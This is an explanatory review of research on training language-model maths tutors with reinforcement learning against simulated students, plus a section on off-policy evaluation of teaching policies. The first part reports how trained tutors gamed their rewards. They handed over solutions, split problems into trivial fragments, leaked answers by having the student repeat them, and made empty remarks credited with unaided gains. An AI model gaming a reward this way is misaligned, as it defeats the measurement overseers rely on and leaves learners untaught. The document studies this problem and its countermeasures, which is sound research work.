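Collecting test scores from human students is slow. Five semesters of classes with the logic tutor Deep Thought gave its researchers 786 final scores to learn from. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained language-model tutors on simulated students that are also language models. Thousands of lessons and tests can then run in a day. But the reward measures how well a language model does on a test, and a tutor may be able to raise it in ways that would not help a person learn.

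### A dialogue, a test and an update

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, describe the basic method. Their system, which later work calls TutorRL, uses two openly available language models. The tutor is Qwen2.5-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the student is Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. On its own, the student solved about a quarter of the mathematics problems in the training set and the tutor about two thirds. Training repeats four steps:

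1. The two models discuss a problem for up to 16 turns. In half of the cases the student opens with an attempt, and in the other half the tutor speaks first.
2. After the dialogue, the student writes eight separate solutions, and the software checks each final answer against the known one.
3. The share of correct answers becomes the main part of the reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the tutor so that dialogues like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

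In the last step, the algorithm compares the eight dialogues the tutor held about each problem. If their average reward is 0.5, the algorithm makes everything the tutor wrote in a dialogue that earned 0.75 slightly more likely, and everything it wrote in one that earned 0.25 less likely. Comparing dialogues about the same problem keeps the tutor from getting credit for drawing an easy one. As in other Monte Carlo methods, every turn in a dialogue receives the same credit, so the algorithm needs many dialogues to separate good questions from useless remarks. One training run covers about 2,000 problems, or 16,000 dialogues, takes two days and costs about $400 in computing.

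The student model never changes. It "learns" only in the sense that its input includes the dialogue when it answers, so without the dialogue its ability is the same as before the lesson.

### The tutored problem as the test

In TutorRL, the student is tested on the problem it has just discussed with the tutor, and it can still read the whole dialogue while answering. The easiest way for the tutor to raise the score is therefore solution handover, which means giving the student the answer to copy, or so much of it that only a trivial step is left.

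To discourage handover, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had another language model judge each dialogue. One set of instructions asked whether the tutor had revealed too much, and another asked whether its messages were short, natural and left most of the talking to the student. The judge gave two verdicts under each set, and a dialogue passed only if all four were favourable. The reward was

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{ped}} - 1),$$

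where *r*<sub>sol</sub> is the share of correct final answers, *r*<sub>ped</sub> is 1 if the dialogue passed and 0 if it failed, and *λ* is the size of the penalty. If the student gets six of eight answers right, the reward is 0.75 for a dialogue that passes and 0.25 for one that fails with *λ* = 0.5.

The right penalty *λ* depends on how much handover adds to the score. Suppose the student solves a problem 95% of the time after being told the answer and 60% of the time after good guidance. If the judge catches every handover, guidance gives the tutor a higher reward when the penalty is above 0.35. If the judge catches only half of them, the penalty has to exceed 0.70. On a harder problem, where the student succeeds only 10% of the time after guidance, it has to exceed 0.85 even with a perfect judge. A single value for all problems will be too small for some of them, but a very large one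 teaches the tutor to withhold help that a student needs.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors with six values of *λ* and tested them on 500 new problems, using a judge model from a different company.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Dialogues with handover |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, *λ* = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, *λ* = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
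| Trained, *λ* = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, *λ* = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained, *λ* = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained, *λ* = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash (Google's tutoring model) | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Without a penalty, training tripled how often the tutor gave away the answer, even though its instructions forbade this. The student's solve rate rose to about 60%, close to the share of problems the tutor could solve itself, roughly as one would expect if the student were copying. Some tutors trained with little or no penalty broke the problem into fragments such as "2+3=?", which left the student nothing to work out.

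Larger penalties mostly reduced how often tutors handed over solutions, and mostly lowered the solve rate. However, the tutor with *λ* = 1 handed over more solutions than the one with *λ* = 0.75, so chance differences between training runs probably account for some of the gaps in the table. In a stricter variant, any failed dialogue earned −1 regardless of the student's test score. The solve rate rose by 12.6 points under that rule, compared with 7.6 points when the reward excluded the test, so the test score still provided a training signal beyond the judge's verdicts.

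Neither set of judging instructions asked whether the tutor's mathematics was correct. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print, as an example of good guidance, a dialogue in which the tutor accepts a wrong answer. In the problem, someone means to press the square key on a calculator, presses the square-root key instead, and gets 9. The displayed number must have been 81, so the intended result was 81², or 6,561. The tutor says the original number must be 9², asks the student to calculate it, and congratulates the student on reaching the final answer, 81.

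Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test on new problems would measure learning more accurately than their reward does. The group changed the test in its next system.

### A new problem with the tutor's words hidden

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) takes its title from Koedinger and Aleven's 2007 term for the problem that too little help leaves a student stuck, while too much does the student's work. The paper's training method, EDUARDO, again uses Llama-3.1-8B as the student, but tests it on a different problem without showing it what the tutor said.

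The new problem is a variant of the tutored one that can be solved by the same method. For example, the tutored problem might ask for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, and the test for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034, which is 50, so a tutor that reveals the first answer has not revealed the second. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the variants. The researchers kept a variant only if the same model, starting afresh, got the intended answer and the student found it about as hard as the original. This produced 8,671 pairs.

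Before the test, the software replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)", so the student sees only what it wrote itself. An explanation therefore helps on the test only if it led the student to write something useful.

The researchers measure the student's starting level on the variant before any tutoring takes place, from 16 attempts. After the dialogue, the student makes 16 more attempts. If *p*<sub>pre</sub> and *p*<sub>post</sub> are the shares it gets right, the gain is

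$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}} & \text{if } p_{\text{post}} > p_{\text{pre}} \\[2ex] p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The upper line is Hake's normalized learning gain, so a student who goes from 4 to 10 correct answers out of 16 has a gain of 0.5. The lower line avoids the extreme negative values of Hake's formula, and a drop from 95% to 85% counts as a loss of only 0.1.

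Finally, a judge model applies two pass-or-fail tests to the dialogue, which Macina and colleagues call gates. One fails any dialogue with a handover. The tutor may not state the answer before the student does, name the key method before the student has attempted anything, or lay out the whole solution and leave only the arithmetic. Phrasing a step as a question doesn't excuse it, so asking "what do you get when you factor out *x*?" counts as revealing that step. The other gate fails dialogues in which the tutor makes a mathematical error, calls a correct step wrong or leaves a student's mistake standing. The gates enter the reward as follows:

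$$R = \begin{cases} \Delta \times \gamma_{\text{eff}} & \text{if both gates pass and } \Delta > 0 \\ \Delta & \text{if both gates pass and } \Delta \le 0 \\ -0.2 & \text{if either gate fails.} \end{cases}$$

The factor *γ*<sub>eff</sub> reduces the gain when the tutor is wordy. It equals 1 if each message stays within 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the tutor's private reasoning stays within 512 tokens per turn. If every message is twice the limit, the factor halves the gain.

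If the student's gain is 0.5 and the tutor was brief, the reward is 0.5 when the dialogue passes both gates. If that tutor gave away the solution, the reward is −0.2, however much the student improved. In TutorRL, a tutor that gave away the solution could still receive a positive reward if the student's score rose by more than the penalty.

Hiding the tutor's messages doesn't fully prevent it from leaking answers, because the student's own messages stay visible. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state the answer and then ask the student to repeat it, which put the answer in the student's messages. The correctness gate therefore also fails dialogues in which the tutor asks the student to repeat its words. Other tutors made empty remarks and were rewarded for improvement that the student would have made anyway. Both behaviors game the assessment, much as human students do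 when they click through hints to get the answer, but here the tutor is doing it.

### Handover at no cost to the score

Macina and colleagues expected the new test to make handover useless. To check what each part of their design contributed, they trained the smallest tutor, with 4 billion parameters, once with the full method and again with each part removed in turn. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used to compute the reward, judged the results on 494 new problems. The last column gives the share of replies that an automatic scoring model rated above a human tutor's reply at the same point in a stored dialogue.

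| Training | Gain on the new problem (95% interval) | Dialogues with handover | Replies preferred to a human tutor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two gates | 0.23 (0.20 to 0.27) | 61% | 65% |
| Test on the tutored problem instead of a new one | 0.23 (0.19 to 0.27) | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 (0.20 to 0.27) | 13% | 65% |

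Removing the gates doubled the rate at which the tutor handed over solutions, but the student's gain barely changed. Macina and colleagues explain that the simulated student improves by about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it. As the researchers intended, handover no longer raises the reward, but it doesn't lower it either, so training discourages handover only when the gates penalize it.

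This result supports learning-based rewards less than the full system's performance suggests. The test score was supposed to distinguish teaching from telling, but in this experiment a judge with a written definition of telling did so instead. Results from the larger models also suggest that the score distinguishes them poorly. Training reduced the share of dialogues in which a 14-billion-parameter tutor gave away the solution from 98% to 32%, but the student's gain rose only from 0.19 to 0.21. Even tutors that gave away the answer in 83% to 93% of dialogues produced gains of 0.13 or 0.14. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts at the tutored problem, and they advise against ranking tutors by gain. Dialogues with a tutor that says nothing useful could serve as a control to measure how much of the gain comes from those attempts.

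People can do worse after being given answers, as the Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot did. Teachers hold back answers to avoid this effect, but the simulated student doesn't show it. The gates account for it with a rule. That may be sensible, but the rule is based on research with human students rather than on the simulation.

The experiment has several weaknesses, most of which Macina and colleagues list themselves. They trained one model size from one random starting point and examined one saved version of each tutor. The intervals in the table reflect the choice of test problems but not variation between training runs, and in TutorRL handover varied by several points between similar settings for no clear reason. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the jump from 31% to 61%, but it could explain the smaller gaps. The last row is the least reliable because 27% of that tutor's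 turns reached the student empty after private reasoning had used up the available space, and an empty message can't give anything away.

Measured rates of handover also depend heavily on the judge. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B handed over the solution in 29% of dialogues according to Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and in 93% according to Macina and colleagues. The two papers used different instructions and judges, and Macina and colleagues defined handover much more broadly. The rates are therefore comparable only within one paper.

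Macina and colleagues also argue that the gates need no tuning, since nothing else in the reward conflicts with them. The same settings worked for all four sizes of tutor, but not equally well. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, gave away solutions in 9% of dialogues, the same as before training, while the other three did so in 25% to 32%.

### Teaching moves that grew and vanished

The reward isn't tied to any particular teaching technique, so changes in the tutor's habits show which techniques the training favoured. Macina and colleagues measured these habits on 100 scenes from TutorMoments, a set of tutoring situations taken from real lessons. The tutors continued each scene with a simulated student based on a different model from the one used in training. A judge then sorted the tutors' messages into 13 kinds of move.

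| Move | Largest tutor before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify a step | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The gates account for the drop in explaining and supplying answers. Since the shares add up to 100%, the other moves had to grow. Proportional growth would have brought requests for justification to about 13% and guiding questions to about 33%, but training raised both above those levels. Macina and colleagues attribute the rise in requests for justification to the hidden messages. A student that explains a step can still read its written reasoning during the test.

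The tutor's instructions during training may have helped too. They don't name techniques, but they include the claim that students remember far better what they "put into their own words". The reward may have strengthened a habit that the instructions already suggested, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The tutor's requests for independent work fell to zero. Good tutors gradually withdraw support because students will eventually have to solve problems alone. In EDUARDO, each dialogue covers one problem and ends with the test. Setting independent work uses up turns in the current dialogue, but the benefit comes several problems later, after the reward has been given. In a toy model of forgetting, a tutor rewarded for the next test chose cramming for the same reason. Designers could extend each episode to several problems and allow less help on each, but credit assignment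 would become harder as episodes got longer.

Affirmations stayed rare because the reward doesn't depend on them. The simulated student doesn't get discouraged, bored or anxious, and it can't leave. The designers of the volume tutor had to add a penalty for quitting because its students were children who could stop.

Instructions alone can produce much of the same behaviour. On TutorMoments, a judge scored from 0 to 1 how rigorously each tutor pushed students to reason. With ordinary instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48 and EDUARDO's largest tutor 0.44. With instructions that spelled out the judging criteria, Claude rose to 0.92 and EDUARDO only to 0.67. EDUARDO has the advantage of scoring well on other criteria, such as building on what the student can do, without detailed instructions, and it uses far fewer tokens for private reasoning. It beat the human tutors in 89%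 of comparisons on MathDial, a collection of mathematics dialogues, up from 82% before training. However, online workers played the tutors in MathDial, and another language model played the students. On Eedi, a collection of authentic tutoring dialogues, EDUARDO's share fell slightly after training, from 84% to 82%.

### The next answer as the reward

A tutor can also earn its reward turn by turn, without a test at the end. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, gave each possible tutor message a score,

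$$s = \lambda\,y + (1 - \lambda)\,r,$$

where *y* is the predicted probability that the student's next reply will be correct and *r* is a quality rating from GPT-4o, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4o rated whether a message was accurate, identified the error, gave a useful hint, withheld the final answer and encouraged the student. The researchers set *λ* to 0.5, so the two parts counted equally. The prediction came from a model fitted to MathDial, where the students are GPT-3.5, so *y* estimates how one language model, playing a pupil, would answer.

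The researchers trained the tutor on stored dialogues, without having it talk to students. For each point in the dialogues, they collected four candidate messages, one from the human tutor and three from language models, and paired those whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They then trained a Llama-3.1-8B tutor to prefer the better message in each of 9,662 pairs.

The predicted chance of a correct reply rose to 0.65, compared with 0.49 for messages from GPT-4o and 0.45 for those from human tutors. The trained tutor's quality rating was almost the same as GPT-4o's. In one dialogue, a student is working out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 per half dozen. The human tutor reminds the student about the cost and says to try again (predicted chance 0.33). GPT-4o works out the profit on half a dozen and asks for the total (0.59). The trained tutor asks "how much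 is $50 divided by 2?" (0.84). GPT-4o rated its own message and the trained tutor's message 10 out of 10, so the trained tutor's easier question gets the higher score, 0.92 compared with 0.80.

A tutor can raise this reward, like other rewards for correct answers during practice, by asking smaller questions. A smaller step is often good teaching, and this student had just confused dozens with half dozens. Scarlatos and colleagues report that most of their tutor's questions ask for more than simple arithmetic. But Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues count fragments of the solution such as "2+3=?" among their tutors' shortcuts, and the reward of Scarlatos and colleagues distinguishes a well-chosen small step from an empty one only if GPT-4o's rating does. A final test on a problem that the student has to break into steps alone would separate the two.

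Scarlatos and colleagues also asked two university students to rank the messages by how likely each was to lead to a correct reply. The trained tutor had the best average rank, 1.75 out of 3, compared with 2.12 for the human tutors and 2.13 for GPT-4o. But the two raters' rankings had a correlation of only 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The prediction model agreed with the raters little better, at 0.08. The researchers attributed the low agreement to near-ties between messages. Even so, the predicted probabilities have little independent support.

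### A judge's ratings as the reward

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the tutor using a judge model's ratings instead of a student's test score. The judge rates each dialogue as a whole on eight aspects, including whether the tutor is accurate, avoids handing over the answer, asks guiding questions and gives emotional support. The accuracy rating applies to the tutor, so the tutor gets no direct reward when its student solves a problem. A dialogue that the tutor leaves incomplete scores zero on every aspect.

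A plain average of the eight ratings would mostly reward emotional support if ratings for support varied widely between dialogues while ratings for accuracy barely moved. PEARL therefore rounds each rating to one of five levels, compares it with the same rating for other dialogues on the same problem in units of their standard deviation, and then averages the eight results. It also penalizes long dialogues. The trained tutor needed 15 exchanges per dialogue without this penalty and 6.9 with it, compared with 5.3 before any training.

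The simulated student is more elaborate than those in TutorRL and EDUARDO. Software lists the pieces of knowledge that a problem requires, records which ones the student has mastered, and updates the record during the dialogue. Five other settings, such as perseverance and attention, affect how the student behaves. The student can make mistakes, ask for help or go off topic.

An outside judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the trained tutor 84.2 out of 100 on average, up from 69.1 before training. Most of the increase came from avoiding handover (41.1 to 76.5) and getting students to reflect on their own thinking (37.0 to 82.6). In blind comparisons of dialogues, experienced teachers preferred the trained tutor to the untrained one 66% of the time, counting ties as half, but they preferred the general-purpose models GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash to PEARL.

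These results show that PEARL's dialogues look more like good teaching to a model and to teachers, which is what the system was trained for. Its judge agreed with teachers on which of two dialogues was better in 82% of 300 pairs, and in 69% of the pairs where the difference was small. Unlike TutorRL, an algorithm that rewards such ratings can't gain from handover, but it also can't detect when a method that teachers admire teaches little. The Harvard students misjudged their physics classes in that way.

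### Gains in a simulated student and in a person

A simulated student can sound convincing and still be a poor source of reward. Chang and colleagues showed experts replies to real tutoring dialogues and asked whether each was authentic or simulated. The experts were right 61.8% of the time for PEARL's student, against 50% for guessing, and slightly more often for two older simulators. This tests how a reply sounds, but a reward depends on whether the student's later results change with the teaching as a person's would, and a model can imitate a confused pupil's sentences without that. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey of language-model tutors, and warn that an easily exploited simulator will reward the wrong thing without anyone noticing.

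Macina and colleagues prefer a simulated student that makes its own errors to one instructed to act confused. A model told to act confused can stop whenever the dialogue seems to call for it, so a tutor may get credit for a change that required no teaching. Their student, Llama-3.1-8B, fails most of the problems on its own, and a dialogue earns a reward only if the model then fails less often. However, its errors may differ from children's, so a tutor may learn to correct one language model's mistakes without ever encountering the belief, common among children, that multiplying always makes a number larger.

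In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) instead trained a student model on records of real lessons. The records cover more than 100,000 hours of one-on-one teaching from Polygence, a tutoring company where Perczel and Chow work. They consider students simulated by prompting alone too uniform and not authentic enough. They use their simulated student to compare tutors, but do not reward a tutor for the student's test results. Training on real lessons should make a simulated student talk more like a real one, but researchers would still have to check that it responds to good and bad teaching as real students do.

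Even a simulated student that perfectly copied a real student's replies during a lesson would not reproduce forgetting over the following days. The student model can use the whole dialogue while the text is in its context and none of it after the software removes the text. The test therefore can't favour methods such as spaced practice, which counteract forgetting. The instructions in TutorRL and EDUARDO also tell the simulated student that cooperating with the teacher is in its interest because it will face a test. A tutor trained only with cooperative students gets no practice in handling students who game the tutor.

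A simulated student's learning gain can replace a person's only if the relation between the two stays the same for each new tutor. The EDUARDO experiment gives reason to doubt that it does, because simulated students gained equally from tutors that people would probably not learn equally from. Researchers could check by giving the same tutors to simulated students and to people, then comparing how the tutors rank by learning gain in each group.

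Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues state that they did not test their tutors with real students, as do Scarlatos and colleagues. Macina and colleagues evaluated EDUARDO on stored dialogues and other simulated students, and in the PEARL study teachers read dialogues with simulated students. In the wider field, Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of conversational tutors and found that 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, while 34 measured any later result, which could include results from simulated learners or performance on the task. Evidence on human learning gains was scarcer, and evidence on transfer or retention was scarcer still.

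The closest human trial in their survey is the Taipei programming course, but reinforcement learning chose only the difficulty of the problems there. No test score from a real or simulated student had shaped the chatbot's replies.

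## Testing teaching policies offline and in trials

Researchers can test a tutor before it is used with real students by using simulated students or records of past lessons. If a tutor varied its decisions and kept a log, researchers can estimate how students would have scored under a policy that nobody has used yet. This is called off-policy evaluation. It appeals to tutor designers because a classroom trial takes months, can test only a few policies, and leaves students who get a bad policy learning less.

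### Reweighting old lessons

The standard method is importance sampling. Suppose a tutor makes two decisions in each lesson, each time tossing a coin to choose between telling the student the next step and eliciting it with a question. Eight students have taken the lesson and a test. The designers are considering a new policy that would tell with probability 0.8 at the first decision and elicit with probability 0.8 at the second.

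| Decisions | Gains of the two students who had them | Chance with coin tosses | Chance under the new policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell, tell | 4 and 6 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Tell, elicit | 10 and 14 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| Elicit, tell | 5 and 7 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Elicit, elicit | 6 and 8 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The weight is the chance of a lesson under the new policy divided by its chance under the old one, so lessons that the new policy would produce more often count for more. The eight gains average 7.5 points. Multiplying each gain by its weight before averaging gives 9.84 points, which is the estimate for the new policy. For *m* students and *T* decisions, the calculation is

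$$\hat V = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\pi(a_{i,1})\,\pi(a_{i,2}) \cdots \pi(a_{i,T})}{q(a_{i,1})\,q(a_{i,2}) \cdots q(a_{i,T})}\; R_i ,$$

where *Rᵢ* is student *i*'s result, *π* is the probability that the new policy would have taken the logged action, given what the tutor knew at the time, and *q* is the same probability for the old policy.

The method needs no model of how students learn. Its estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many sets of logs it would average out to the new policy's true value. But the old policy must have had some chance of taking each action the new one would take, and the designers must know that chance. Choosing actions by coin toss meets both conditions. If teachers had made the decisions, they might have told the answer mostly to struggling students, and the reweighted scores would then make telling the answer look worse than it is.

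An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one case. A policy that always tells first and always elicits second gives a weight of 4 to two of the eight students and 0 to the others, for an estimate of 12. The coin could easily have assigned three students to that sequence. If those three had also gained 12 points on average, the estimate would have been 18, more than any student gained. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of students brings it back to 12. This version varies less, but it is biased in small samples.

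### Why long lessons are harder to evaluate

Each extra decision multiplies the weights again, so a few students dominate the average. The effective sample size, a rule of thumb for the resulting loss of precision, is roughly the number of students one would have to teach with the new policy to get an equally precise estimate. It equals the number of logged students divided by the average squared weight. If the old policy chooses between two actions by coin toss and the new one picks its preferred action 80% of the time, the average squared weight is 1.36 for one decision and 1.36<sup>*T*</sup> for *T* decisions.

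| Decisions per student | Logged lessons that match a policy with no randomness | Effective sample size of 1,000 logged lessons, 80% policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 541 |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 158 |
| 19 | 1 in 524,288 | 3 |
| 305 | about 1 in 10<sup>92</sup> | practically 0 |

The logic tutor Deep Thought made about 19 decisions per student, and Cordillera made about 305. If coin tosses had made every decision in Deep Thought's logs, its 786 students would count as about two by this measure. A new policy that stays closer to the old one keeps more of the data but has less room to improve on the old policy. When Ruan and colleagues searched their logs for a better guide in the volume story, they tried adding a penalty for a small effective sample size.

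They also had 108 combinations of settings to choose from, and as with the CK-12 hints, the highest estimate in such a search tends to be too high. If all 108 policies were equally good and their estimates had independent errors, the highest estimate would be too high by about 2.5 standard errors on average.

When rewards arrive during the lesson, a better formula weights each one using only the decisions made before it. For example, a reward after the second decision can't depend on the fifth, so its weight covers only the first two. If the only reward is a final test, every decision comes before it, so its weight is still the product over all decisions.

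The doubly robust estimator reduces noise in another way, by starting with a model's prediction and using the weighted data only to correct it. For example, a model might predict that a hint leads 70% of students to the right answer. If a random half of 1,000 students saw the hint and 60% of them answered correctly, the correction is −10 points and the estimate becomes 60%. The result is right on average if either the model or the logged probabilities are right. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) builds on estimators of this kind for contextual bandits, which treat each choice of exercise as a single decision, so the weights don't multiply. Its reward is immediate and depends on whether an exercise is suitably difficult for the student, so the estimate measures a proxy for learning instead of performance on a later test.

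A small change in a policy can also produce a large rise in its estimated value. In a course project at Stanford, Bora trained a tutoring policy on logs with conservative Q-learning, a method that lowers the estimated value of actions the logs rarely contain. About 11% of the policy's choices shifted, but its estimated value rose by 60%. The inflation grew as Bora made the policy less random, which fits the arithmetic above. This is a student project with no trial to compare the estimates with, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

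### Choosing a policy for a fractions game

Off-policy evaluation works best with short sequences and large logs. *Refraction*, a fractions game in which players split laser beams to send the right amount of power to each spaceship, had both. Over 500,000 people had played it, but many quit early. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) looked for an order of topics that would keep players playing.

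The early game had seven topics of two to four levels each, such as halves, ninths and spatial reasoning. The software chose a topic six times, so it left one out, and some topics had to come before others. This allowed 560 fixed orders and many policies that adapted to the player. A player earned 1 point for each completed topic after the first, but the last topic counted only if the player also finished a test level. For about six weeks, the version on BrainPOP, an educational website for schools, picked topics at random, and 11,300 players reached the first choice.

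Mandel and colleagues then compared two dozen candidate policies on these logs by importance sampling, weighting each reward only by the decisions before it. They trained each candidate on part of the data and evaluated it on the rest. They split the data into five consecutive periods rather than at random, because the mix of players changes during school holidays and a policy should work in weeks outside its training data. They also subtracted the random policy's score in each period, so that an unusually good week wouldn't make every candidate look better.

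The best candidate compressed 4,500 measurements of a player's moves into two numbers and used them to estimate which of ten hidden states the player was in. A version with 20 states predicted players' behaviour better, even on held-out data, but led to a worse policy, so a tutor designer who chose the model with the most accurate predictions would have chosen the wrong one. Mandel and colleagues explain that a model can fit well by predicting details that don't matter for choosing a topic.

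They tested their choice on 2,000 new players, with 500 under each of four policies.

| Policy | Result in the trial |
|---|---|
| Random order | Baseline |
| Game designers' order | Slightly below random (*p* = 0.39) |
| Best fixed order from the logs | No significant gain over random (*p* = 0.11) |
| Adaptive policy | About 32% more reward than random (*p* = 0.002) |

The adaptive policy mostly chose between two sequences. Players who seem to have done well in the introduction went on to halves, and the others got spatial puzzles without mathematics. The gain was 0.38 topics, or about one extra level per player. All the trial averages fell within the intervals estimated from the logs, though many of those intervals were wide.

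The trial is good evidence that logs can identify a policy that earns more reward, and the designers' order did worse than random choice despite extensive playtesting. The trial is much weaker evidence that players learned more mathematics. Mandel and colleagues counted completed topics because players who can quit at any time rarely take a final test. They acknowledge that players can get through most levels by trial and error, which is partly why they excluded the first topic. A policy that postpones the mathematics for weaker players will keep some of them playing longer, but those players may not learn more about fractions.

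### Judging a policy by the model that produced it

Most teaching policies involve too many decisions for importance sampling, so researchers often fit a model of learning to the logs instead, compute the best policy for that model, and use the same model to predict how well the policy will do. The prediction is usually too high.

Part of the reason is noise. Suppose telling and eliciting both succeed half the time, and the logs contain ten cases of each. The policy picks whichever has the better record, and that record averages about 59%, so the model predicts 59% while students will succeed 50% of the time. This error doesn't cancel out over many situations, because in each one the policy tends to pick the action whose success rate the data overstate. The error may have affected Cordillera's first policies, which fell short of their predicted rewards. Separately, Mandel and colleagues criticize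 the estimate used there because it needn't approach the true value even with unlimited data.

More data won't help if the student model has the wrong form. A model without forgetting will predict as much learning from a crammed schedule as from a spaced one. If a policy is trained on that model, testing it on simulated students built from the same model won't reveal the error, because they don't forget either.

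### The robust evaluation matrix

*Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) proposes evaluating each policy with several models of learning, including models that played no part in producing it. Each row of the matrix is a policy and each column a model fitted to past data. Suppose three models predict these average test scores:

| Policy | Model without forgetting | Model with forgetting | Model with prerequisites |
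|---|---|---|---|
| Current fixed order | 70 | 55 | 60 |
| A, derived from the first model | 82 | 50 | 61 |
| B, a simple review rule | 74 | 60 | 64 |

Policy A is clearly the best under the first model, but it would do worse than the current order if students forget in the way the second model assumes. Policy B's predicted gain is smaller but holds under every model, so B is the safer choice for a trial. A cautious designer would try a new policy only if it beats the old one under all the models.

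The method grew out of a failed experiment. Its developers had built a fractions tutor for grades 4 and 5 and tested five policies on more than 300 students. A model had predicted gains for the adaptive policies, but the trial found no significant differences among the five. The 2017 paper applies the matrix to this case and to a concept-learning task from earlier work. In these two cases, the matrix could detect both a policy likely to disappoint and one likely to help.

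After testing the matrix on experiments whose results they already knew, the researchers used it to choose a policy for a new trial. In the first experiment, one group's policy had assigned only a quick type of problem, so its students finished about 48 problems on average, compared with 28 or fewer in the other groups. The simulations had assumed that every student would finish 40. The researchers now included time in every model and tried a policy that gave the quickest problems first and skipped any whose skills the student had probably mastered. The matrix predicted that this policy would beat the earlier one by 0.31 to 2.23 points on a 16-point test, and most models predicted a difference of at least one point.

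In the trial of 220 students, those taught with the new policy averaged 7.97 points on the post-test, and those taught with the old one averaged 8.12. Learning gains were larger with the new policy, at 1.55 points against 1.32, but neither comparison showed a significant advantage for it. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones, so a modest benefit is still possible, but the results showed no sign of the predicted full point.

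The developers found two likely causes. First, the children differed from those in the earlier data, and later analysis predicted a much smaller benefit for students from one school district. Second, the new policy changed the order of the problems. In the old logs, students had usually reached the quick problems after many others, and had probably solved them quickly because of that practice. When the new policy put those problems first, students took much longer over them. All the models had drawn solution times from the same logs without regard to order, so they were all wrong in the same direction, and comparing their predictions in a matrix could not reveal the mistake.

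### Forty-one experiments with students

By the end of 2018, researchers had run at least 41 controlled experiments comparing a policy learned from student data with another way of ordering instruction. This count excludes policies whose designers set the model's parameters by hand, but includes simple rules that act on a fitted model, such as Atkinson's rule for choosing German words. At least 19 other papers derived policies from logged data without testing them on students, and at least 23 more used only simulated data.

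In 21 of the experiments, a learned policy did significantly better than every baseline on some outcome, usually a post-test or the time to mastery. In four it helped only students with low scores, in four it beat some baselines but not others, in ten there was no significant difference, and in one a baseline did better. These published categories add up to 40, so one experiment is unaccounted for. A learned policy's success depended heavily on what it was choosing.

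| What the policy chose | Experiments in which it beat every baseline |
|---|---|
| Independent items to memorize, mostly vocabulary | 11 of 14 |
| Examples that teach a single concept | 4, a majority |
| Type of activity, such as a worked example or a problem | 4 of 10, and 4 more for low scorers only |
| Order of connected topics, such as fractions skills | None |
| Something other than learning (time per problem, levels completed) | 2 of 2 |

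Vocabulary is the easiest case to model. Learning the German for "chair" hardly affects learning the German for "table", so the policy can treat each word separately, and psychologists have studied forgetting for over a century. Of the three experiments in this group that didn't succeed, two either used a model without forgetting or compared such a model with others. This group also included the only experiment in which a learned policy did worse than the alternative. A scheduler based on response times, with parameters taken from theory instead of data, beat a policy based on Atkinson's memory model fitted to data.

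Connected topics are harder to model because what a student can learn next may depend on everything they have learned so far, and modeling that takes far more data than most tutoring systems have. Most of these experiments also taught school mathematics, which the children were learning in class at the same time. The effect of an hour of fractions problems in a different order is therefore hard to distinguish from everything else they learn about fractions.

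Learned policies succeeded less often in classrooms than in laboratories. Of 15 classroom experiments, three found that the learned policy was significantly better than the baselines, and four found a benefit for some students. Of the other 26 experiments, 18 found that the learned policy was significantly better. Laboratory students often start with no knowledge of the material and learn it only from the software, in one session, which makes differences between policies easier to detect. Schools need to know whether a policy still helps without those conditions.

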